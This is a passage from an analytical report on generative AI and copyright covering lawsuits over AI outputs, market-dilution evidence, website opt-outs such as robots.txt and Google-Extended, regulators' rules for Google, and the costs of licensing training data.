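In its own case, Midjourney argued in July that *Cox* protects it from contributory liability for what some users do, and that the studios haven't alleged any clear encouragement. The studios replied that the decision doesn't bar claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A ruling for Midjourney on the contributory claim wouldn't end the case, because the studios also accuse it of infringing directly.

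Disney has a similar complaint against Google. In December 2025 its lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in which they called the company a "virtual vending machine" for copies of Disney's characters, according to AllEars' *Disney Sends Cease and Desist to Google Over the Use of AI* (2025). The letter covered characters from *Frozen*, *Moana*, *Star Wars* and other films, and named Google's image and video generators as well as YouTube. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reported that Disney also accused Google of refusing to adopt technical safeguards that its competitors already used.

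Google removed the AI videos that Disney had flagged, some of them made with Google's own generator, Veo. It also pointed to Content ID and Google-Extended, according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist*. Google's June paper recommends such removals, but they wouldn't stop Veo from making more videos. Google-Extended wouldn't help much either, because it lets Disney refuse only the use of its own websites, and pictures of Elsa appear on thousands of others.

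### What owners can win by suing over outputs

Lawsuits over outputs have advantages for copyright owners. A studio can produce its evidence by typing a prompt, and judges are used to comparing a copy with an original. Several courts have ruled for owners or let their claims proceed.

| Case | Alleged copies | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraman case, Guangzhou, 2024 | Pictures of a Japanese superhero | AI provider liable |
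| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs | Developer liable; OpenAI has appealed |
| Authors and news organisations v. OpenAI, New York, 2025 | Text in ChatGPT's answers | Claims over outputs may proceed |
| Disney v. MiniMax, California, 2026 | Film characters | Judge refused to dismiss |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich, 2026 | Music of six songs | Developer liable; Suno can appeal |

*Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Goodyear, 2024) describes the Chinese decision as the first on infringement by generative AI. These results are good evidence that the law can reach AI outputs. But the courts that held AI companies liable were in China and Germany, and the two American rulings decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

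The cases also favour owners of very famous work. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* notes that because outputs differ, a court may have to judge each one for similarity and fair use. Disney can afford to litigate that way over Elsa much more easily than a novelist like Bartz can over one novel.

A lawsuit over outputs can still involve the training data. The studios' case against Midjourney began with pictures of their characters, but on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to hand over its training images and videos. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) says the material covers five generations of Midjourney's models, and that the company must copy it into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers.

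In Munich, Suno's outputs also helped GEMA win its claim over training. Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the court applied American law to the training and rejected fair use. It distinguished the California rulings for Anthropic and Meta because the authors' books in those cases hadn't reappeared in the outputs users saw. It also counted against Suno that the company had bypassed YouTube's download protection to get the songs. American courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law, but Judge Alsup had drawn the same distinction.

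## Whether training harms authors when no output copies them

If a model trained on Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* never repeated any of it, she could still lose money. Readers might buy thrillers that other people wrote with the model instead of hers, or the developer might have paid her if it had needed permission. A rule that covered only outputs would give her no claim for either loss. US courts consider such losses under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work, but judges disagree about which ones count.

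### Sales lost to copies

Google's proposal covers the case in which a chatbot gives a user the text of a book, which can replace a sale. It misses a case that the U.S. Copyright Office pointed to, in which companies produce material specifically for training AI. Copying that material to train a model can replace a sale even if the model never reproduces it.

Suppose a company pays mathematicians to write 50,000 worked solutions and sells the collection to developers. A developer could copy the collection without paying and train a model that never repeats any of the solutions. If copyright applied only to outputs, the company would have no copyright claim, even though the developer had taken its whole product. That result is hard to defend, even for someone who thinks developers should be free to train on novels.

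### The missing licence fee

Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) notes that Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that losing training fees harms authors. They found it circular, because a developer owes an author a fee only if its copying isn't fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Chhabria thought the authors weren't "legally entitled to monopolize" a market for training licences even if one existed.

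The usual answer is that courts should count only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop, which was the limit in the Texaco photocopying case. Judges do enforce this limit. The U.S. Copyright Office cites one court that found no market for licences to copy lawyers' work, because arranging them would have cost too much, and another that found none for a post in an online comment thread. The case for a market is stronger for news archives, because the Associated Press announced in July 2023 that it had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI for training.

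This answer makes the argument less circular, but some circularity remains because what developers will pay depends on what they expect courts to decide. If every court held that training was fair use, developers would have little reason to buy permission for pages they could collect for free, and the licensing market would shrink. But refusing to count the lost fee as harm is also circular, because it assumes that the author had no right to charge it.

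### Market dilution

The Copyright Office thought courts should consider market dilution, in which AI-made works crowd an author's market without copying her. It called this "uncharted territory", but reasoned that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the market and doesn't limit that to the effect of copies. In its example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels went on sale, readers would probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI had trained on, and would have more trouble finding them.

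Dilution can also reduce what authors and musicians earn from subscriptions. Suppose a streaming service shares $1 million among songs that people play 100 million times in total, so each play earns one cent. If AI-made songs add 25 million plays but no new subscribers, each play earns 0.8 cents. A singer with as many plays as before would lose a fifth of her income from the service.

Judge Chhabria endorsed the theory in *Kadrey*, though Meta won. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, quote his remark that "indirect substitution is still substitution". He thought famous authors would probably keep their readers, but that a flood of AI books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. In their account, he left future plaintiffs with four questions to answer:

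1. Can the model produce competing books, now or in the near future?
2. Do those books compete in the same markets as the plaintiffs' books?
3. How much do they reduce the plaintiffs' sales, and is the effect likely to grow?
4. How would the threat differ if developers weren't allowed to copy the plaintiffs' books?

According to the Mass Law Blog, the authors who sued Meta relied mainly on press reports about AI novels "flooding Amazon", while Meta produced data showing that the launch of its model hadn't affected their sales. Meta's data is useful evidence about one model, but it doesn't rule out harm from others. The judge also predicted that dilution will make most training on copyrighted works illegal, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) describes this prediction as dicta, meaning remarks he didn't need to make to decide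 the case.

### Competition without copying

In their August 2026 brief, EFF and Chamber of Progress argued that copyright exists to prevent infringement and shouldn't protect authors from competition. They relied on the Google Books decision, in which the Second Circuit accepted that a reader might find a fact in a snippet and then not buy the book, but didn't count the lost sale against Google because nobody owns the fact. They applied the same reasoning to a model trained on millions of works, including one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* romances. Under that reasoning, copyright doesn't protect Quinn from losing sales to a new romance made with that model if it takes nothing protected from her books.

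The brief also warns that authors could gain control over genres, even though US law leaves tropes and stock scenes free for everyone. Its example is Naomi Novik, a fantasy novelist who told Congress in 2014 that she developed her craft by writing fan fiction. Her later novels presumably competed with the kind of fantasy she had learned from, and the brief argues that the dilution theory would have counted that competition against her fan fiction.

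The warning about genres is overstated. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland's romances and write their own without infringing, because they wouldn't have copied hers. Competing novels remain lawful under the dilution theory, and a court considers the competition only when deciding whether to excuse the copying that came before training. A developer that trained only on licensed romances could flood the market without owing Quinn anything.

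The argument about unprotected interests is much stronger. The Copyright Office itself says in a footnote that the harm must arise from "an interest protected by copyright", and losing a sale to a non-infringing novel doesn't obviously qualify. Supporters of the theory can reply that the developer violated a protected interest when it copied Quinn's book, and that the lost sales followed from that copy. But a court would then have to separate the sales she lost because of the copying from those she would have lost to AI anyway.

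### How much the copying adds

Suppose a thriller writer would sell 1,000 books in a world without generative AI and sells 800 today. If developers had trained only on licensed books and books out of copyright, their models might write slightly worse thrillers, and she might sell 850. On these invented figures, she lost 150 sales to the technology itself and 50 to unlicensed copying, which is the loss that Chhabria's fourth question is about.

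Copying one author's novel would have almost no effect by itself, because one novel hardly changes a model trained on trillions of tokens. Courts can avoid this problem by considering what would happen if copying books for training became widespread. Researchers have a harder problem, since they can't observe a market in which every developer trained only on licensed work. Most have measured the effect of AI as a whole.

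### An experiment with authors' styles

The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of training. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions and sample passages. They then bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on each author's books.

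The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never assessed their own work. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
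| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the originals, so a filter for copied text would probably not have caught them. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of the same length. The $81 excludes the considerable work of turning raw text into a publishable novel.

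These results are good evidence that training on one author's books can produce a convincing imitator. They don't show that readers prefer AI to Rushdie, because the human passages were also imitations. Readers didn't buy anything and might choose differently if they knew a machine had written the passage. The prompted models had already trained on vast amounts of text, so the experiment measures the effect of extra training on one author's books, not of including them in a general model's training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues think fine-tuning a model to emulate an author shouldn't be fair use, but that general models have a stronger claim to it.

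### Books on Amazon

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text, but that these books attracted fewer readers. Authors who were already publishing before the boom kept producing about as much non-AI work as before.

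That is somewhat reassuring, but an author can write as many books as before and earn less from each. Reimers and Waldfogel couldn't observe income directly and estimated readership mainly from the number of ratings a book received. They also now say that AI books have only modestly raised the value consumers get from the book market. The January version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimated that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half.

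*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines daily sales figures with the results of running an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

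The number of books selling in each quarter grew 19-fold over the period while revenue grew ninefold, so average revenue per book fell. This is probably less bad for authors than it sounds. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so it starts with very few and grows as each quarter's releases join the earlier ones. Novels often sell best when they are new, so the average might well have fallen without any AI.

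A fairer comparison counts only revenue from each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale. For books with no detected AI text, this early revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, and where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that genres differ in many other ways.

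The researchers also looked for links to existing books by searching for phrases that appeared in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, and about 38% in the 50 top-earning books without any. This difference can't show that a model copied a particular book, and the human authors evidently reused many such phrases too.

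### Pictures and music

The best evidence that AI works displace human ones comes from stock photography. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace that began accepting AI images in December 2022 but kept them out of some categories for legal reasons. This let them compare similar categories with and without AI images. Total image sales rose 39% and buyers got more variety, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially, and the number of non-AI artists active each month fell by about 23%. The comparison isolates the effect of allowing AI images into a market, but not the effect of training on any photographer's work.

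Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used a similar method to study Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. After an image generator launched in October 2022, AI work soon made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, because the software could not reliably keep characters consistent from panel to panel. Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to commercial sites cut theirs by 14.3%. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Again, these are effects of competition from a generator, whatever its developer trained it on.

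Kim and colleagues cite one study that concerns training on particular works. Peukert and co-authors reported in 2024 that photographers uploaded less after their pictures were used to train AI. The drop matters if copyright is supposed to encourage new work, but it isn't evidence of lost sales, because photographers may be uploading less in protest.

The evidence on music is thinner. The Copyright Office cites a musician whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. The case shows how such songs can take money from a shared royalty pool, but not that listeners preferred them, since the alleged scheme relied on fake streams.

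### Search summaries

News publishers worry more about grounding, because a search engine that summarises an article may leave readers with no reason to visit the publisher's site. The Copyright Office thought grounded answers were more likely to contain protected expression, including summaries that could replace the original.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. The gap between 8% and 15% may exaggerate the summaries' effect, because Google tends to show them for questions that people can answer without reading a whole page.

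Even if summaries caused the entire drop, that would be an effect of grounding, not training. A newspaper could keep its articles out of every training dataset and still lose these visits. It also wouldn't necessarily have a copyright claim, because a summary may satisfy readers with facts alone.

### Google's claim that there is no evidence

Google wrote in its *Contribution to the Commission's Call for Evidence* that using online content for training "does not impact rightholder revenue" and that "there is no evidence that it displaces sales". It cited a 2024 working paper by Bertin Martens, published by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank.

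Google's claim about evidence is still mostly right if it refers to training alone, since none of these studies isolates the sales an author loses because a general model trained on her work. But if the claim means that generative AI doesn't displace human work, it is out of date, since Goldberg and Lam's results had been available for more than a year when Google made its submission. The statement about revenue also goes too far, because a lack of evidence for a loss doesn't prove there was none. Training without payment clearly can reduce the revenue of a company that sells training data.

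Gaps in the evidence helped Meta, but they could hurt other developers, because developers have the burden of proving fair use. In a 2024 decision cited by the Copyright Office, the Second Circuit said that copyright owners may have to identify the markets at risk but "need not present empirical data of their own". Judge Stein has to follow that court in the New York case, so the difficulty of isolating the effect of training could count against OpenAI.

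## Whether opt-outs and licences can work

An author who can't prove that training reduced her sales could still earn money from it if she can refuse permission and a developer wants her work enough to pay. Google's June paper recommends voluntary opt-outs because they "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate". Kent Walker warns that licensing every public work would end AI innovation. Existing controls are too weak to allocate much value. Walker's warning is somewhat persuasive for billions of web pages, but not very persuasive for books.

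### How a website refuses

A robots.txt file is a short list of instructions at a fixed address on a website. Crawlers are supposed to read it before they fetch anything else. A newspaper can tell Google not to use its site for Gemini with two lines, "User-agent: Google-Extended" and "Disallow: /", where the slash means every page.

A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. The formal internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". In the New York litigation against OpenAI, Judge Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and dismissed a publisher's claim that ignoring it amounted to breaking a digital lock.

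Publishers also can't easily check whether Google honours a Google-Extended opt-out. Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler, so Google's ordinary search crawler still collects the page, and Google promises not to use the page for Gemini. A publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawler can check its server logs to see whether the crawler came back, but Google's visits look the same whether or not Google keeps its promise.

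Google announced another control on 3 June 2026, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A switch in Search Console, Google's dashboard for people who run websites, keeps a site out of AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) and AI Mode (a chatbot-style version of search). Google tested it first in the UK, and Search Engine Journal reported that it began appearing on accounts elsewhere in July.

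The table shows what each control does if the company obeys it.

| Control | Training | Grounding outside Google Search | AI summaries in Google Search | Cost to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Google's search crawler | Stops Google making new copies | Stops new copies | Stops new copies | Most of its Google Search traffic |
| robots.txt rule against another company's training crawler | Stops that company making new copies | Often needs a separate rule | No effect | Nothing in Google Search |
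| Google-Extended | Stops it for Gemini | Stops it in Google's other AI products | No effect | No effect on search ranking; possibly fewer visits from Gemini |
| Search Console control | No effect | No effect | Stops them using or linking to the site | All visits from AI Overviews and AI Mode |

The Search Console control is an improvement. Digiday reported that publishers who wanted to avoid AI Overviews previously had to leave Google Search or add a "nosnippet" tag, which hides the preview text under a search result. Walker himself warned in 2019 that showing only titles, web addresses and thumbnails would cut clicks by 45%.

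But a newspaper that uses the new switch may not get its readers back. Google will still show a summary built from other sites, whose content "may appear similar to yours", according to its help page *Search generative AI control*. People rarely click the links inside a summary, according to Pew's figures, so the newspaper loses little by opting out, but it also gains little unless its competitors do the same. Each of them has a reason to stay in and collect the remaining links.

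### The opt-out that didn't cover search

For a time, Google-Extended also covered less training than its description suggested. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. He said the opt-out applied to DeepMind's work, but other parts of the company could train models further for their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025). When a government lawyer asked whether the search division could train Gemini on data that publishers had opted out of training, Collins replied, "Correct — for use in search", according to Futurism's *Permission Planted*.

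The lawyer also produced an internal document from August 2024. According to Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out*, it recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. This doesn't show that half the web had opted out. Leading models train on many trillions of tokens, so 160 billion was probably a small part of what Google held.

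Another document from the case showed that Google had considered giving publishers a choice about AI in search and decided against it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) reported that Google's "hard red line" was that publishers who wanted to appear in search results would also have to accept the AI features.

Google has since changed its position and now tells site owners to use Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models that write AI answers in search. The loophole Collins described therefore seems to have narrowed a good deal, although Google may still use opted-out pages to help its search systems understand language. Publishers learned of the loophole from a witness under oath, which is a reason to doubt voluntary controls.

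### Copies that an opt-out can't reach

A robots.txt file applies to a website, not to a work. If a newspaper sells an article to ten other sites, or somebody pastes it into a forum, the newspaper's file has no effect on those copies.

Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2008, is a bigger gap. A publisher can block its crawler today, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the archive still held articles from publishers that had asked for their removal. Publishers asked Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to stop Google getting opted-out pages from such collections. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA barred Google from getting round an opt-out by, for example, paying someone else to crawl the site, but it still allowed the use of open datasets. It reasoned that these are "available to anyone to use". That is true in practice, but the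 reasoning assumes that the people who assembled the datasets had the right to give the pages away.

Opt-outs also come too late for earlier models. Google introduced Google-Extended in 2023, after it and its competitors had trained on much of the web. Google told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove content it had already added to its search AI models, and the CMA didn't require it to.

A developer can apply an opt-out to pages it has already collected by removing them from its stored data before it trains its next model. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich did this for Apertus, a model they released in September 2025. They checked which sites were refusing AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from crawls made years earlier.

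None of these tools helps much when a work is on a website its creator doesn't control. Andrea Bartz could block every crawler from her own site without affecting a pirated copy of *The Lost Night* on another site. If she found that copy and reported it to Google, Google's filter for pages with valid copyright notices should keep that address out of training, but she would have to find and report each new copy. An illustrator who posts only on social media usually can't edit the platform's robots.txt.

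A register of works would suit Bartz better, because she could list her novel once and a developer could remove it wherever it turned up. Google told the European Commission that international registries of opt-outs could be useful, with some government oversight of their accuracy. In May 2024, OpenAI promised a tool that would let creators identify their works and say how OpenAI could use them, but it missed its 2025 deadline. Matching training data to the listed works is the difficult part, for the same reasons that output filters miss reworded text and new performances of a song.

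### Whether crawlers obey

The publishing executive who told Alice Brooker about 12 million unwanted scrapes was describing one site. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University tried to measure compliance more systematically in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). They changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The experiment covered one institution's sites and mostly bots that identified themselves, so it may well have missed the worst offenders.

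TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about scraping. Its count also seems to include bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it, and some companies argue that robots.txt shouldn't apply to those visits. Even so, both sets of results suggest that opt-outs work fairly well against companies that want to be seen obeying them, but badly against others.

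### Competition authorities step in

The CMA's requirement is the first to make a Google opt-out compulsory. The regulator could impose it because in October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for how a dominant company behaves. Google must let publishers withhold pages it collected for search from both training and grounding, and must not demote them in ordinary results for doing so. It must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI features.

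Of Google's several objections to the plan, the most revealing concerned products outside search, such as the Gemini chatbot, where a single control, Google-Extended, covers both training and grounding. Some publishers wanted to refuse one and allow the other. Google called this "free-riding", because a publisher could accept grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA didn't require Google to separate the two, partly because it saw no evidence that this was necessary to achieve its aims.

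The objection is hard to reconcile with Google's claim about markets. In most markets a seller can sell one thing and keep another. A novelist, for example, can license the film rights to her book but keep the stage rights without being considered a free rider. If Google-Extended is meant to help publishers find out what their training rights are worth, it would work better if they could withhold those rights separately.

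The CMA expects the new controls to improve publishers' bargaining position, and it has said it will consider further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if they don't. According to TechHelp's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, most of the requirement was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages. Nobody can yet say whether the requirement will lead to payments.

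The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. DW reported that Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said it was examining whether Google had imposed unfair terms "while placing rival AI models developers at a disadvantage". The European Publishers Council filed a complaint in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing its investigation.

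The two regulators are using competition law to deal with a problem that copyright opt-outs don't solve. Even a legally binding opt-out, like the EU's, gives copyright owners little bargaining power if they would lose too much by using it.

### The same choice for unequal parties

Gondwe, a journalism scholar, objects that opt-outs formally give everyone the same choice, but some people have far more power to use it. A large media company has lawyers and engineers who can block crawlers and negotiate. A freelance journalist or a small African publisher may not know that a developer has used their work. Under an opt-out rule, the developer collects work by default, and the weaker party has to discover the collection and act before the developer has taken most of the value.

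There is good evidence for his point about knowledge. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a paper first posted in 2024 by researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, surveyed 203 professional artists. Nearly all wanted a tool that would block AI crawlers, but about six in ten had never heard of robots.txt. Many also used web hosts that didn't let them change the file.

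Google replies that opt-outs reduce transaction costs, meaning the expense of finding people and making deals with them. Suppose a developer wants pages from a million site owners, of whom 950,000 don't mind and 50,000 do. If asking each owner costs $20, a permission rule costs $20 million before the developer has paid anyone for content. Under an opt-out rule, only the 50,000 who object have to do anything. This is a serious argument, because most people who put up a personal web page probably don't want to negotiate over it.

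But the saving depends on the 50,000 knowing how to opt out. If only 10,000 do, the other 40,000 look like people who don't mind. High transaction costs also make the default more important, since most people never change it. Google is right that asking everyone would be wasteful, though Gondwe is also right that silence is poor evidence of consent. Better tools would address both concerns. For example, a web host could ask its customers about AI training in plain language when they set up a site. Google also supports an effort by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, to create a common vocabulary for opt-outs, so that owners wouldn't need a different instruction for every company.

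### What Google will pay for

Google will pay for access but not for permission to train on open pages. According to Digiday, access covers material that Google can't freely collect, such as archives, data feeds and work whose owners have opted out of training. An opt-out can therefore turn a page that Google could use for free into one it might pay for, but in Google's view an opt-out doesn't oblige it to buy anything.

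Digiday reported that, for grounded answers, Google distinguishes "expressive" outputs, which name or link to a source and may deserve payment, from "non-expressive" ones, which don't. This usage is odd because, in copyright law, an answer that repeats a journalist's paragraph is expressive whether or not it credits her. A company that paid only when it credited a source would also have a reason to credit fewer sources.

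Google's submission to the Commission lists several programmes that pay publishers:

- Its News AI pilot pays more than 200 publications for extra rights to their content and for special ways of delivering it.
- Google News Showcase pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries.
- Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in search, including in AI features.

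The submission gives no price for any individual deal, because Google regards the terms as confidential. Extended News Previews, the largest of the three by number of publications, is a licensing programme for the right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019. Its size is at least some evidence that payments spread more widely when the law gives owners a right they can license, though Google would probably say that it values news anyway.

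### What licences have cost

Other deals give some idea of prices. The Wall Street Journal reported the figures below for News Corp and the New York Times, Reuters reported the one for Reddit, and Wiley published its own. HarperCollins's terms became public after an author posted the offer he received, and Bloomberg identified Microsoft as the buyer.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
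| News Corp, 2024 | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit, 2024 | Google | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times, 2025 | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins, 2024 | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, half to the author |
| Wiley, financial year 2025 | Several developers | $40 million in total |

Most of these deals combine training with other things, such as current news for a chatbot's answers, so they don't show how much developers pay for training alone. The Reddit deal is the hardest to reconcile with Google's position, because anyone can read most Reddit posts without paying. Google can say it was buying a fast, well-organised feed, which is consistent with paying for "access to and delivery of" content. But the deal, which pays Reddit and not the people who wrote the posts, shows that public writing can be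 worth a lot to a developer when the seller controls an efficient way to collect it.

Books are easier to price because a developer can count them. The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 a book, so a million books at that rate would cost $3 billion.

A settlement over piracy is a poor guide to the price of a licence, though. Anthropic agreed to the amount to avoid a trial that could have cost it far more, and it got no right to train on the books in future. A developer seeking a licence is buying permission in advance, and can choose other books if it dislikes the price. The settlement also paid the same for every title, whereas developers in a market would pay more for a current medical textbook than for a forgotten memoir.

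Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) give a much cheaper hypothetical example in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If Cambridge University Press licensed about 141,000 titles for $5 million and passed 20% to the authors, each author would get about $7 a book. The table applies the three prices to a million books.

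| Basis | Price per book | A million books |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge example | About $35 | $35 million |
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 | $3 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 for three years | $5 billion |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, so none is very reliable. The Cambridge deal is hypothetical, and Microsoft presumably chose HarperCollins titles it especially wanted. But none of these sums would end AI innovation at a company of Google's size. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend at least $175 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects. Three billion dollars is less than 2% of that.

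### Billions of pages

Web pages are a different problem because each is worth so little. Suppose a developer wants three billion pages and offers one cent for each. The content would cost $30 million, which is affordable. But if it takes five minutes to find a page's owner and agree terms, at $30 an hour, the developer would spend another $2.50 a page. That comes to $7.5 billion, or 250 times the cost of the content.

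Walker's warning is most persuasive here. It is weaker against the licences that rights holders mostly want. The Authors Guild, for example, says developers don't need to license everything online. A single agreement with a newspaper could also cover a million pages.

Automation might reduce the cost of dealing with everyone else. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets a site charge crawlers a fixed price per visit. Two months later, a group that included Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site put its terms in robots.txt. No leading developer had agreed to follow those terms at launch. If training on public pages is fair use, a developer has little reason to agree, except to get past a technical block.

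Licensing costs can also fall on people who aren't building chatbots. Schneider and colleagues describe scientists who extracted recipes for making metal oxides from about 12,000 research papers and then trained a model to suggest new ones. They call the burden of negotiating a licence for each such use "frequently prohibitive". This is a good reason to exempt non-commercial research, but not to exempt a company that wants the same papers for a commercial product.

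### Training without anyone's permission problem

If developers can build good models from text whose owners already allow its use, they have less need for everyone else's. A great deal of copyrighted text comes with an open licence that lets anyone reuse it. So even if training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible", as OpenAI told the House of Lords, developers might not need text whose owners haven't given permission.

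Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested the idea in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, computer code and Wikipedia. They trained two models with seven billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar computing power. They did particularly well on coding and factual knowledge, and worse on some tests of common sense.

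That was an impressive result, but Llama 2 was already two years old. Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better. Alibaba used far more text and also used text it hadn't licensed, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered. But the two are connected, because nobody has found 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text. The Common Pile team had to repeat some of its sources to reach two trillion. It also had to watch for people who attach an open licence to somebody else's work, a problem that careful developers can reduce but probably not eliminate.

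Apertus was a test of a less demanding rule, under which a developer may use public web pages unless the site has refused. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It performed about as well as other models whose developers had published their data and methods, but worse than the best commercial ones. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, measured the effect of opt-outs more directly by comparing pairs of small models, one trained with the opted-out sites and one without. Leaving the sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge but hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers own much of the best material.

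These experiments suggest that developers could respect opt-outs with little loss of performance and buy licences for the specialised material that opt-outs remove. The experiments don't show that anyone could build one of today's leading models from openly licensed text alone, and no company has released a competitive model trained that way. The small models tested may also be a poor guide to larger ones, which can learn more from rare pages.

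Licensed data has worked better for image generators. Adobe trained Firefly mainly on its own stock library and public-domain pictures, and sells it to businesses that worry about copyright. But Adobe already owned a huge library with contributors under contract, and no equivalent exists for all written knowledge.

### The Oxford Economics report

Google's economic case rests partly on a report it commissioned, Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026). The firm scored the copyright rules of Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, and compared the scores with each country's performance in AI. Countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, especially in research and development.

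A comparison of seven countries can't show that copyright made the difference. Singapore has flexible rules, but it is also rich, well connected and good at attracting investment. Douzenis, who worked on the report, acknowledges in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* that "many factors" explain Australia's modest position and that legal flexibility alone isn't enough. South Korea also complicates the pattern. It has a general fair use rule but no specific exception for data mining, yet Stanford University's AI Index has ranked it first in the world for AI patents per person.

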